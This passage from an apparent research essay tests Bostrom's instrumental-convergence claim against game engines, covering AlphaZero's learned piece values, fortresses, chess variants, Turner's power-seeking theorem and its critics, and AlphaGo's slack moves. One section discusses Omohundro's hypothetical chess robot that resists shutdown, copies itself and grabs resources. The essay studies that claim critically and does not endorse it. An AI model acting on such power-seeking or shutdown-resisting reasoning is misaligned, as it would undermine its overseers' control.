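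### Search and the learned estimate

An engine may capture a rook because its search has followed the line to a win, or because its value network has learned that players with an extra rook usually win. In the first case, the preference for the capture disappears as soon as the line stops winning. In the second, it can persist in a position where the rook is useless, until deeper search or more training corrects the estimate. The agent Bostrom describes works out the means to its ends, so it resembles the search more than the network.

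*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined which of the two comes first during training. It studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex players rely on patterns such as the *bridge*, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to connect the stones.

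Lovering and colleagues tested 21 saved copies of the program from different stages of training. To see whether it used a pattern, they built 100 boards on which a player would lose without using it. To see whether the network encoded the pattern, they trained probes on its activations and compared them with probes trained on scrambled boards. They recorded when each measure first rose 5% above its starting level. Play on the test boards improved before probe accuracy did. The search also began to pass the tests earlier than the network's own move proposals. They conclude that the search seems to discover the patterns, and that the network learns them as it is trained to match the search.

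The order fits Smith's failed chess runs, in which piece values hardly emerged when the program searched too little to exploit extra pieces. But Hex has no captures, so extending the result to material is an analogy. The test boards were also only a few moves from a win or loss, which favours the search because it can reach the actual result. The search rarely gets that far from the middle of a chess game, so the learned estimate matters more there.

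Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge they didn't show that what the network encodes affects its play. Schut and colleagues partly showed this for chess. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. They tested strategic themes, not material, but their experiment shows that concepts in the network can change its choice of move.

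### Fortresses and useless pieces

A learned estimate goes wrong in positions where extra material doesn't help a player win as it usually does. Human players make this mistake too. In a 1970 game that The Spectator also describes, Laszlo Hazai was losing and offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took it, and Hazai closed the position so completely that Petrosian's queen could never get in. Petrosian gained six pawns' worth of material but only drew a game he could have won by delaying the capture.

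*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes Stockfish making the same kind of mistake in a computer tournament game against Leela. Leela had built a fortress, but Stockfish rated the position +7 in its own favor after examining 11 billion positions, and its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that +3 means a chance of winning above 99%, yet the game was a draw. Their own network, trained on games that an earlier Leela-style program had played against itself, gave a 76.3% chance of a draw and found the only move that held the position.

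Stockfish has probably improved since then. Its developers announced in January 2026 that Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", because it adjusts its evaluations according to patterns found during the search. They gave no figures for this improvement, and their announcement of Stockfish 19 later that year doesn't mention fortresses.

AlphaZero can make this mistake too. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested it on 53 positions, mostly fortresses and other blocked positions, and counted its evaluation after search as right if it was close enough to the true result. Some are variations on a position by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black has an extra queen, two rooks and three bishops, but neither side can make progress.

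| Engine and setup | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, short training, 1 million simulations | 3.64% |
| The same, with half its self-play games starting from puzzle positions | 96.23% |
| AlphaZero, long training, 100 million simulations | 45.28% |
| Stockfish 15, 20 minutes per move | 56.6% |

The longer search explains little of the difference between the first and third rows, because AlphaZero with the longer training and only 1 million simulations still gets about 41%. The longer training probably explains much of it, and the scoring may explain some, since the authors used two different limits for how close an answer had to be.

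AlphaZero achieved the improvement in the second row without being given the solutions. It played on from the positions and used the results to correct its estimates. This suggests that the original failures came from inexperience with such positions. But what it learned was narrow. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 positions and tested it on 17 held back from the same families, it got 88% right. When they held back the Penrose position and all its variations, it got 12% right.

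AlphaZero could also err in favour of the side with fewer pieces. In the Penrose position, where White has only a king and four pawns, its network without search wrongly predicted a win for White. With search, it predicted a loss for White, which is also wrong.

The team also built variations by adding pieces that can't affect the result, which is nearly a direct test of whether the engine values material for its own sake. Their notes on individual positions describe a web version of Stockfish running below full strength. It correctly evaluated the Penrose position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but got it wrong when Black had two, although the second bishop was as useless as the first.

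An example from Monroe and Chalmers shows the opposite response. Black can trap White's rook with a pawn move, partly because White's own pawn on b2 is in the rook's way. Their network gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 5.6% chance of losing, an expected result of 0.35. When they remove the b2 pawn, Black gains a pawn's worth of material but can no longer trap the rook. The expected result falls to 0.12, and the network no longer favors the trapping move. In this position at least, the network rates the chance to trap the rook well above an extra pawn.

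### The calibration check

Individual positions don't show whether an engine overrates material in general. If the value network's estimates are right, *v* already reflects all the information that material gives about the result. Among positions with the same *v*, average results should therefore not depend on material. A researcher could check this in three steps.

1. Let the engine play many games against itself at a fixed strength. For each position, record *v*, the material lead *d* of the player to move and the eventual result *z* for that player.
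2. Calculate the error *z* − *v*.
3. Among positions with similar *v*, find the number *c* for which *c* × *d* best predicts the error.

If *c* is close to zero, knowing the material balance barely improves on the engine's estimate of the result. A negative *c* means that the engine overrates material, and a positive *c* means that the engine underrates it. Suppose *v* is 0.2 in a large group of positions. In half of them the player to move is a pawn ahead, and the average result is 0.1. In the other half that player is a pawn behind, and the average result is 0.3. Then *c* is −0.1, so the engine overrates a pawn by 0.1.

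Training should remove such an error, because *v* is trained to reduce squared error, and in the example replacing *v* with *v* − 0.1*d* would lower the average squared error by 0.01. A fixed bonus for material is therefore unlikely to persist in positions that are common in self-play. This is probably the best general reason to think that AlphaZero's network values material only as far as it predicts winning. It also explains why the errors occur in fortresses, which are too rare in self-play to correct the estimate much.

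No published check of this kind on AlphaZero seems to exist. Such a check should use the engine's own games, because results from human games also depend on how well people exploit extra pieces. It would also make sense to test blocked and open positions separately. If the engine overrates material in blocked positions and underrates it in open ones, the errors could cancel out and give a *c* of zero over all positions. Draws need attention too, since *v* doesn't show how likely they are. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) explains that Leela's network avoids this problem because it can estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

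### Whether an estimator can pursue anything

A critic could accept all this and still object that a value network can't pursue material as a means or an end, because it only estimates results and doesn't plan or act.

That is true of the network alone, but the convergence claim can be stated in terms of behaviour, as the claim that systems built for many different goals will tend to act in ways that gain the same resources. In AlphaZero, the system that acts is the whole program, including the search and the rule for choosing a move. Zahavy and colleagues rate AlphaZero about 1,000 points lower when it follows the network's move proposals without searching, a gap at which the weaker player would hardly ever win. The whole program generally takes material when this improves its expected result and gives it up when something else improves the result more. The behavioural claim doesn't depend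 on whether anything inside the program wants the material.

The behavioural version leaves out part of Bostrom's argument. An agent that can work out that resources are useful should seek them even in situations it has never met, but one that has only learned a habit of taking pieces may not, as AlphaZero's results on unfamiliar fortresses show.

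## Checking whether the same subgoals serve other goals

AlphaZero, other engines and human players all play to win the same game, so comparing them can't show that material is useful for many goals.

Bostrom's definition requires a subgoal to be useful for a wide range of goals as well as in a wide range of situations. Chess engines provide plenty of evidence about situations, since an extra rook usually helps in both the opening and the endgame, against strong and weak opponents. But something can be useful in many situations and still serve only one goal, like a corkscrew, which opens almost any bottle of wine but is good for little else. To test whether material is useful for other goals, researchers have to change what counts as winning while keeping the board and pieces the same, as some chess variants roughly do.

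### AlphaZero under nine changed rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, each with one main rule change. They wanted to find versions of chess with fewer draws and less memorized opening theory, but they also estimated the value of each piece.

1. They trained a separate AlphaZero for each set of rules, for a million steps with the same settings.
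2. Each one played 10,000 games against itself at about a second a move, with some randomness in the first ten moves by each side so that the games varied.
3. To positions from these games they fitted the tanh formula that McGrath and colleagues later used, but with the final result *z* in place of the network's value *v*, and divided every weight by the pawn's.

The numbers therefore measure how much each piece helped AlphaZero to win, regardless of how its network evaluated the piece. This is the right measure for testing whether material is useful under other rules. A pawn is worth 1 throughout.

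| Variant | Rule change | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | Players may never castle (tuck the king away behind a rook) | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares at once | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
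| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
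| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values change most when pawns become more mobile. Pawns that can step sideways are much stronger, so the other pieces are worth fewer pawns. Tomašev and colleagues observed that AlphaZero frequently traded a knight or bishop for two pawns in this variant, which would usually be a bad trade in ordinary chess. An engine that placed a fixed value on knights wouldn't have adjusted like this.

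The self-capture games support the same conclusion. AlphaZero captured at least one of its own pieces in 52.5% of them, and 86.9% of the pieces it captured this way were pawns. Such a move can open a line for an attack or give the king an escape square. On average, pieces still had close to their ordinary values.

But eight of the nine changes don't change the goal. They alter which moves are legal, so they extend the range of situations in which material helps. The exception is Stalemate=win. Stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check, is a draw in ordinary chess. In the variant it ended 37.2% of the games that had a winner, though this overstates its importance, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate instead.

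The rook and queen are worth somewhat less in this variant than in ordinary chess, possibly because an extra pawn wins more endgames when the defender can't escape through stalemate. That would raise the value of the pawn, the unit in which the other pieces are measured. But the rook also drops to 5.02 when players can't castle, and the estimates come without margins of error, so the difference may mean little. In any case, the variant barely changes the goal. Kramnik, who assessed the variants for the study, found that counting stalemate as a win makes little difference before the endgame.

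Ratios of this kind also don't show whether material helps or harms its owner, which matters for more radical variants. If every piece harmed its owner in the usual proportions, dividing by the pawn's negative weight would still give 3, 3, 5 and 9. To tell the difference, a researcher has to check the signs of the weights before dividing.

### Other ways to win

Atomic chess changes the goal a little more, because a player can win by blowing up the enemy king as well as by checkmate. Every capture sets off an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any pieces on neighbouring squares except pawns. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) gives an example in which a single bishop capture removes six pieces, including the bishop.

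*Finding the value of pieces*, an undated blog post from the free chess server Lichess, gives piece values for atomic chess and for crazyhouse, in which players can put the pieces they capture back on the board as their own. The values come from regressing game results on piece differences in 100,000 positions for each variant, excluding positions where the last move changed the material. The games came from Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants.

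| Game | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Atomic | 1 | 1.53 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 5.57 |
| Crazyhouse | 1 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.94 |

Extra pieces still help in atomic chess, and the ranking of pieces by value is the same as in ordinary chess. Pawns are worth more relative to the other pieces because they survive explosions next to them. Pav analyzed human games on Lichess, adjusting for the players' ratings, and found that piece values are also smaller in absolute terms, so an extra piece improves a player's chances less than in ordinary chess. Both results need some caution as evidence about outcome-trained engines. Fairy-Stockfish isn't one, and Pav warns that games between engines with built-in piece values may be biased by those values. He recommends repeating the analysis with AlphaZero-style engines.

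In three-check, a player can also win by giving check three times, and in king of the hill by bringing the king to one of the four central squares. Extra pieces should help with both, since they can give checks or clear the king's path, but both goals also give a player more reason to sacrifice pieces. This argument is based on the rules, and a regression on engine games would show how far it holds.

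In Horde chess, the two players have different goals. White starts with 36 pawns and wins by checkmate, while Black starts with the standard pieces and wins by capturing every white piece. Capturing is therefore a means to checkmate for White but the goal itself for Black, much as territory is the goal in Go.

Losing chess, which Lichess calls antichess, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that material always helps. A player wins by having no legal move, usually after losing every piece. Captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take. Pav reports that pieces have negative value in this game, although he thinks that their placement matters far more than their number. For example, White can open by moving either the king's pawn or the queen's pawn one square, and both moves leave material level. An exhaustive computer analysis proved that the king's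 pawn move wins for White, whereas the queen's pawn move gives Black an easy win.

The negative values come from human players. There is less evidence from self-play, but it also indicates that the usual values don't carry over. Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) had programs learn piece values from their own games in losing, atomic and crazyhouse chess. The learned values were quite different from those of ordinary chess, and programs using them generally played better than programs using the values programmers had chosen before. A stronger test would be to add a knight to one side in thousands of antichess positions and see whether the value network of an outcome-trained engine gives that side a lower estimate. *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant* (Algeskog, Erngård et al., 2024) describes a suitable kind of engine, which combines a neural network with search as AlphaZero does.

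Chess problems called selfmates suggest that material can help even a player who is trying to lose. In a selfmate, White has to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White. Composers often give White a powerful army, because forcing an opponent to do anything takes strong pieces. These are composed positions, so they don't give an average value for a rook. But they do show that aiming to lose doesn't by itself make pieces a burden, as they are in antichess, where the rules count pieces against their owner.

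Hex has no captures, so neither player can gain a material advantage, and their stone counts never differ by more than one. A convergent subgoal that covered both chess and Hex would have to be more abstract than pieces, such as control over what the opponent can do.

The variants suggest that material serves goals that involve forcing things on an opponent. We can't infer from them how common such goals are among all possible goals, because people made most of these games by altering chess and usually kept checkmate, so the sample leans heavily towards goals for which pieces are useful. A claim about goals in general also needs some way of counting goals.

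### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check whether the same subgoals serve other goals. A very small game illustrates the idea. A player can capture a piece or decline. Capturing lets the player choose any of three endings, A, B or C, while declining leads only to ending D.

If the four endings get rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Capturing is therefore the best choice in three cases out of four, even if the player doesn't value captures in themselves.

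The result also holds without drawing the rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. The largest reward falls on D in 6 of these and on A, B or C in the other 18, so capturing is again best three times out of four. Turner and colleagues call the set of these assignments an *orbit*. They say that something holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members count for it as against it.

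The proof pairs sets of rewards. If declining is strictly better under some set of rewards, D has the highest reward, so swapping the rewards of A and D makes capturing strictly better. Every case that favours declining therefore has a partner that favours capturing, and declining can't be better in a majority of cases. The same argument works in larger environments if the futures open after one action contain a copy of those open after the other, meaning that swapping some states in pairs and leaving the rest alone turns the smaller set of futures into part of the larger one. In general, this guarantees only that the action with the larger set is favoured at least as often as the other. The figure of three quarters comes from counting cases in this particular tree.

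Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average value of a state to an agent whose goal is unknown:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward an agent can expect from state *s* if it acts optimally, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E is an average over reward functions. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes what the agent gets without doing anything, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If the rewards in the small game are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the player stays in the chosen ending for good, the position after the capture has a power of 3/4, the expected highest of three draws, while the position after declining has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw.

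The most widely applicable result is that agents maximizing their average reward over unlimited time tend to end up in the larger of two separate sets of lasting outcomes, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but not its score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other states. For most reward functions, including many unrelated to eating dots, the best policy therefore avoids dying immediately. This comes closer to Bostrom's wide range of goals than anything in the chess variants.

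More power doesn't always make an action the better choice. In another example, one action leads to a state that can reach three final outcomes, and a second action leads to a state that can reach only two of them. The first state has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with independent uniform rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour. Similarly, a chess player can waste time taking a pawn while the opponent attacks.

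### A fixed goal and an opponent

The rules of chess fix the reward of every ending. If D is checkmate and A, B and C are draws, a player who wants to win declines the capture, and the other 23 ways of assigning the rewards don't matter. AlphaZero has one goal, and it learned to take pieces from game results. The theorem describes a population of goals, so it can't explain why AlphaZero takes them.

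The theorem also assumes a single agent. Suppose the opponent picks the ending after the capture and wants the opposite of what the player wants. Capturing then gives the player the worst of A, B and C, which beats D only if D is the worst of all four. With random rewards, that happens one time in four instead of three in four. An opponent who follows a fixed rule could count as part of the environment, and the theorem would apply again, but an opponent in self-play keeps adapting.

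The toy tree assumes that capturing leads to more endings than declining, but real captures may well lead to fewer. After a knight is captured, no later position can contain it, while a player who declines the capture can often make it later. For an agent with random preferences among final board positions, counting endings might therefore favour leaving every piece on the board. Material is useful in chess because it gives a player more control over which ending is reached. With three endings and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a player who chooses the ending can expect 3/4, and one whose opponent chooses can expect 1/4. Winning a rook moves a player some way from the second case towards the first, even though it reduces the number of positions either side can reach.

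Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, but they do not claim to have proved that advanced AI will seek power.

### What the critics would make of chess

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* accepts part of this. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that Gallow, too, finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow doubts that disempowering others is a way to do this, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. His doubt about disempowering others resembles the worry about captures in chess. Taking the opponent's pieces removes possibilities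 from the board, so a preference for open options doesn't translate directly into a preference for material. The analogy is limited because a chess player loses nothing of value when the opponent has fewer good replies.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal has some truth in it, and he tries to state it more generally than Turner and colleagues did. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. This model fits chess better than one in which rewards accumulate along the way. He represents an agent's final goals as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and ignorance about those goals as a random utility function whose distribution treats all outcomes alike.

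Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all of an agent's options. An invented example, much simpler than his proof, shows how this can happen. One option lets the agent choose between two outcomes. The other has a 50% chance of letting it choose among four outcomes and a 50% chance of leaving it with only one.

| How much agents value an outcome | Sure choice between two | Gamble on four |
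|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 1 with a probability of 10%, otherwise 0 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The sure choice is worth more on average to agents whose values are evenly spread, but the gamble is worth more to agents that value few outcomes. We therefore can't tell which option has more power without knowing something about what the agents value.

An observer who knows only the material often cannot tell which of two chess positions is better. In the queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search, White stood better or worse depending on where one black pawn stood, even though the pieces on the board were the same. AlphaZero can compare any two positions by their expected results because its goal is fixed.

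Tarsney argues that convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The equivalent in chess is an overwhelming lead in material, such as a queen and two rooks against a lone king. A player with that lead can force checkmate, usually arrange a stalemate, or give away the queen and rooks for a draw, so the lead is useful for nearly any result the player might prefer. The exception is losing by checkmate, which a lone king can't deliver.

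Thorstad's main objection is to the step in Bostrom's definition from the claim that a resource increases the chance of achieving many goals to the claim that agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. Agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

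AlphaZero has almost no gap between what would help it win and what it pursues. It has one goal and no moral constraints on pursuing it, and training strengthens whatever helped it win, so it generally takes material when that would help. The remaining gap comes from limited skill. In Smith's failed runs, the random players didn't learn to value extra pieces because they couldn't exploit them. But an engine trained to win while capturing as little as possible would leave many useful pieces alone. Games with a single goal are therefore an unusually favourable case for convergence, and AlphaZero's behaviour is weak evidence about agents with several goals. Thorstad makes the separate point that even an agent that pursues power need not pursue a catastrophic amount of it.

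Thorstad also challenges the way Turner and colleagues count. He imagines adding Dreamland to their example, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. The same objection applies to the small chess game. If ending D is split into nine endings that differ only in where a harmless pawn stands, and all twelve endings are given random rewards, capturing is now best in only 3 cases out of 12.

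A defender of the theorem could accept that result, or reply that any sensible agent would value the nine endings about equally because they are so alike. The reply is clearly right for chess, since the position of a harmless pawn doesn't affect who has won. But Thorstad points out that making this reply means giving up the counting argument, because shutdown might also be much like many other states. The number of endings depends partly on how finely someone chooses to divide them.

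His last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on a rearrangement of them. Most rearrangements of a kind person's values would favour robbing an old lady, but that is no evidence of how likely that person is to rob her. Turner and colleagues offer their result as a default for cases with no other information, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. AlphaZero's reward is known exactly, so no default is needed. The theorem is more useful for systems whose goals nobody knows, but how much weight it deserves there depends on whether training makes some goals much more likely than others, which the theorem doesn't model.

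### Convergence inside and outside the game

Stephen Omohundro made a chess player one of the first examples of instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing these things would help it win more games of chess.

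Neither AlphaZero nor any other engine described so far has done any of this. A sceptic might take that as evidence against Omohundro, since engines have played vast numbers of games and none has tried to obtain a second processor, though more computing power would plainly help them. Zahavy and colleagues found, for example, that AlphaZero judged more fortresses correctly when it searched further.

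This objection is weak because AlphaZero had no way to act outside the game. Its only possible actions are legal moves, and its input describes the board and a few facts about the game, but not the machine it runs on. Nobody switched it off during training and recorded a loss, so its value network had no chance to learn that being switched off hurts its results. Omohundro's robot can act outside the game and work out how those actions would affect its chess, so AlphaZero's good behaviour is weak evidence of how that robot would behave.

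An engine restricted to legal moves can show only that certain means are useful within chess. Its pursuit of rooks doesn't show that it would pursue computers if it could. Anyone who uses AlphaZero as a small model of Omohundro's robot needs a separate argument for extending the result beyond chess.

Researchers could test whether engines learn to acquire more search by adding one action to several games: a player may double its own search for all remaining moves by giving up something useful in that game. They would train a separate engine on each game, with the result as the only reward, and see whether it learned to make that trade. It probably would in most of them, because AlphaZero's method relies on search in chess, shogi and Go, and Algeskog and colleagues also use search in antichess. Extra search should help even in antichess, where extra pieces are a burden, and in Hex, where there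 are no pieces to capture. That would make it a better candidate for a convergent subgoal than material, and closer to the "better thinking" on Bostrom's list. The experiment still wouldn't show that an engine would seek more computing power if nobody had included that option among its moves.

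## Finding slack moves and explaining them

An engine that takes territory only because it helps to win gains little by taking more once the win is safe. Go players saw behavior that fits this in 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo sometimes played moves that seemed to lose points while it was ahead. But a move that looks wasteful may protect the win or just be a mistake, so each case needs checking.

### How to identify a slack move

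The most reliable way to find slack moves is to compare each move played with the alternatives, using a strong engine such as KataGo that estimates the final score as well as the win probability. A move is slack if it keeps the win but another move would have won by more.

Suppose the engine estimates that the move played has a 99% chance of winning and an expected margin of 3.5 points. If another move also has a 99% chance but an expected margin of 6.5, the slack move gave up three points without improving the chance of winning. If the other move has only a 96% chance, the slack move gave up three points for a safer win. The checking engine should be clearly stronger than the one under study, or search for much longer, because otherwise the disagreement could be the checking engine's mistake.

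Nobody had such an engine at AlphaGo's level in 2016, so the judgement that its moves were slack came from professional players. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) argued that when a much stronger player rejects the move a professional thinks best, the professional has probably misjudged the position. He had to qualify this within days, after AlphaGo lost a game with moves that really were bad.

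His argument is also weaker near the end of a game, when few areas are still open and strong players can count them. Bill Spight makes this point in the forum discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (Spight, lightvector and others, 2017). He thinks counting points predicts the winner better as the end approaches, and that at some stage people probably judged endgames better than the programs of the time.

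Under the area scoring that AlphaGo used, the two players' totals before komi normally add up to the 361 points of the board, so the difference between them is odd. With a komi of 7.5, White can therefore win by 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on, and Black by 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and so on. A commentator who counts territory under Japanese rules may see a player lose a point that makes no difference to the final margin under area scoring.

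### AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

All five games of the 2016 match ended by resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so the evidence consists of particular moves rather than final margins.

The professional Younggil An described AlphaGo's move 80 in game 1 as slack. In *Four More Games*, Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, wondered instead whether AlphaGo already evaluated its position as winning and was removing the opponent's remaining possibilities in that area to reduce the risk of losing. This was a guess, because he had no access to AlphaGo's evaluation of the move.

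Commentators also called move 167 of the 211 in game 2 slack. Lovering and colleagues suggest in the supplement to their Hex study that AlphaGo may have wasted a move because it estimated that it was winning. But Lee's previous move had threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top, and according to Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), AlphaGo answered by securing points in the centre instead. If the centre was worth as much as the top, AlphaGo lost no points by playing there.

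Game 5 is better documented because Fan Hui had AlphaGo's own estimates. In *Challenge Match*, Fan puts its win probability at 56% after move 26. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones, although commentators had already found a strong way to connect them. Fan checked the data and found the win probability had barely changed. It had passed 70% by move 68, partly because the dead stones made a later attack work. The exchange wasn't a slack move in the strict sense, since AlphaGo hadn't yet secured the win. Fan thought AlphaGo had received some compensation but might have missed a chance to finish the game.

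By move 144 the estimate had reached 92%, and Lee resigned after move 280. Spight found a much smaller lapse near the end. By his count, AlphaGo's move 264 was worth 1 point when a move worth 1.25 points was available. He called it a misstep, not a mistake, because it didn't lose the game and may not have lost even a point. If the rest of the board had been different, the same choice could have lost the game.

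The best-known case came in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match. AlphaGo had led by 10 to 15 points early on, according to the Engadget report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximizes its chances of winning, not its margin.

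If the early lead was real, it shrank by roughly 10 to 14 points. Some of that could be due to good moves by Ke Jie, and the early figure may have been too high. Hassabis described what DeepMind trained the program to do, which makes a shrinking lead unsurprising, but his explanation doesn't show which moves lost the points.

### AlphaGo's games against itself

DeepMind also published games that AlphaGo played against itself, where a human opponent can't explain the slack moves. The American professional Michael Redmond reviewed these games in a video series. By one viewer's account, he often found that the winning side led by 1.5 or 2.5 points about 20 moves before the end, then played several inferior moves and won by half a point. Redmond's explanation was that the program's goal was to win and the win was already certain.

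Part of this could come from how the score is counted. With a komi of 7.5, White can't normally win by 1.5 points, so a 1.5-point lead during the game has to change by the end. But a fall from 2.5 to 0.5 is a real loss of margin.

The half-point finishes are weaker evidence than they seem, because AlphaGo resigns games it evaluates as clearly lost. The games that reach a final count are therefore mostly close, and close games would often end by half a point even if both sides tried to maximize their score. Redmond's identification of inferior moves is more useful evidence than the final scores.

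A more dramatic loss of points in the same series probably isn't slack. In game 10, Redmond thought White was ahead at move 113 and ready for a peaceful endgame. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 10 (Part 2)* (2017) reports that by move 121, White had given away about 20 points in an unexpected trade. The trade led to a fight in the centre that put ten groups in danger. An engine protecting a safe lead would have no reason to start such a fight. Either AlphaGo judged the position before the trade differently from Redmond, or it made a mistake.

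### Slow wins in Hex

In Hex a player either connects their two sides or doesn't, so no win is larger than another. An engine can still take longer to win than necessary, and Lovering and colleagues found that their AlphaZero-style program, which played on a 9-by-9 board, often did.

In one Hex position, Black can win immediately by filling a cell that completes its chain. Black can also play a neighbouring cell that leaves two ways to finish, which guarantees a win on its next turn. Lovering and colleagues ran the program's search 100 times on this position, and most runs favoured the slower move. MoHex, an older Hex program, takes the immediate win because its programmers added a rule to prefer the shortest connection.

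In another position, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a connection. When the program played on from there 100 times, it used more moves than necessary in 49 of the games, and some of the moves it chose did almost nothing. It valued most of Black's moves above 0.98 on the scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to a win probability above 99%.

These are the clearest recorded cases of slack, because anyone can verify that Black wins either way. The slower move is neither safer than winning at once nor a risk to the result. The training formula has no term for speed, so it didn't reward the program for finishing quickly.

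The first position also shows that a program can choose the slower of two moves even when it doesn't rate them exactly equal. The search gave the immediate win a value of 1 and the slower move a slightly lower value. Given those values, a program that strictly maximized its probability of success would have finished the game. But the search also depends on which moves the network proposes, and those proposals can decide the choice when the values are nearly equal.

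Slack moves can also mislead researchers who test what an engine has learned. An engine that has learned to use bridges may still not use one if another move also wins. The engine that Lovering and colleagues tested passed their tests less often on boards that it could also win in other ways.

### Why extra points stop mattering

An invented formula shows how this can happen in Go. Suppose that at some stage of the game the win probability depends only on the lead in points:

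win probability = 1/(1 + exp(−lead/2))

Two extra points are then worth a great deal in a level game and almost nothing in a one-sided game.

| Lead | Win probability | With two more points | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 99.998% | 0.003 |

The curve never becomes flat, so an engine with the exact probabilities would still take the two points at a lead of 20, unless taking them reduced its chances in some other way. But real engines only estimate the probabilities. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the engine compares a move that gains two points with one that gains none. It picks the worse move about once in 700 tries at a lead of 10, and 49% of the time at a lead of 20.

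An engine that chooses almost at random among winning moves tends to lose some of its lead, because in most positions only a few moves keep all the available points. When the lead becomes small enough for losing more points to matter, its estimates for different moves diverge again and it starts to defend its points.

At the end of a game, the curve relating lead to win probability becomes a step. If an engine has followed every remaining line to the finish, a lead of half a point wins as surely as a lead of twenty. The engine is then indifferent to the extra points, even if its estimates contain no errors.

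Real estimates don't follow such a neat curve. Spight had the impression that programs underestimated the winner's chances late in the game, enough that someone betting on the favourite at the program's odds would make money. AlphaGo's 92% at move 144 of game 5 may be an example, since Fan considered the win secure by then. An engine can therefore be practically certain to win without its estimate being close to 100%. Indifference depends on whether the estimates for the available moves differ.

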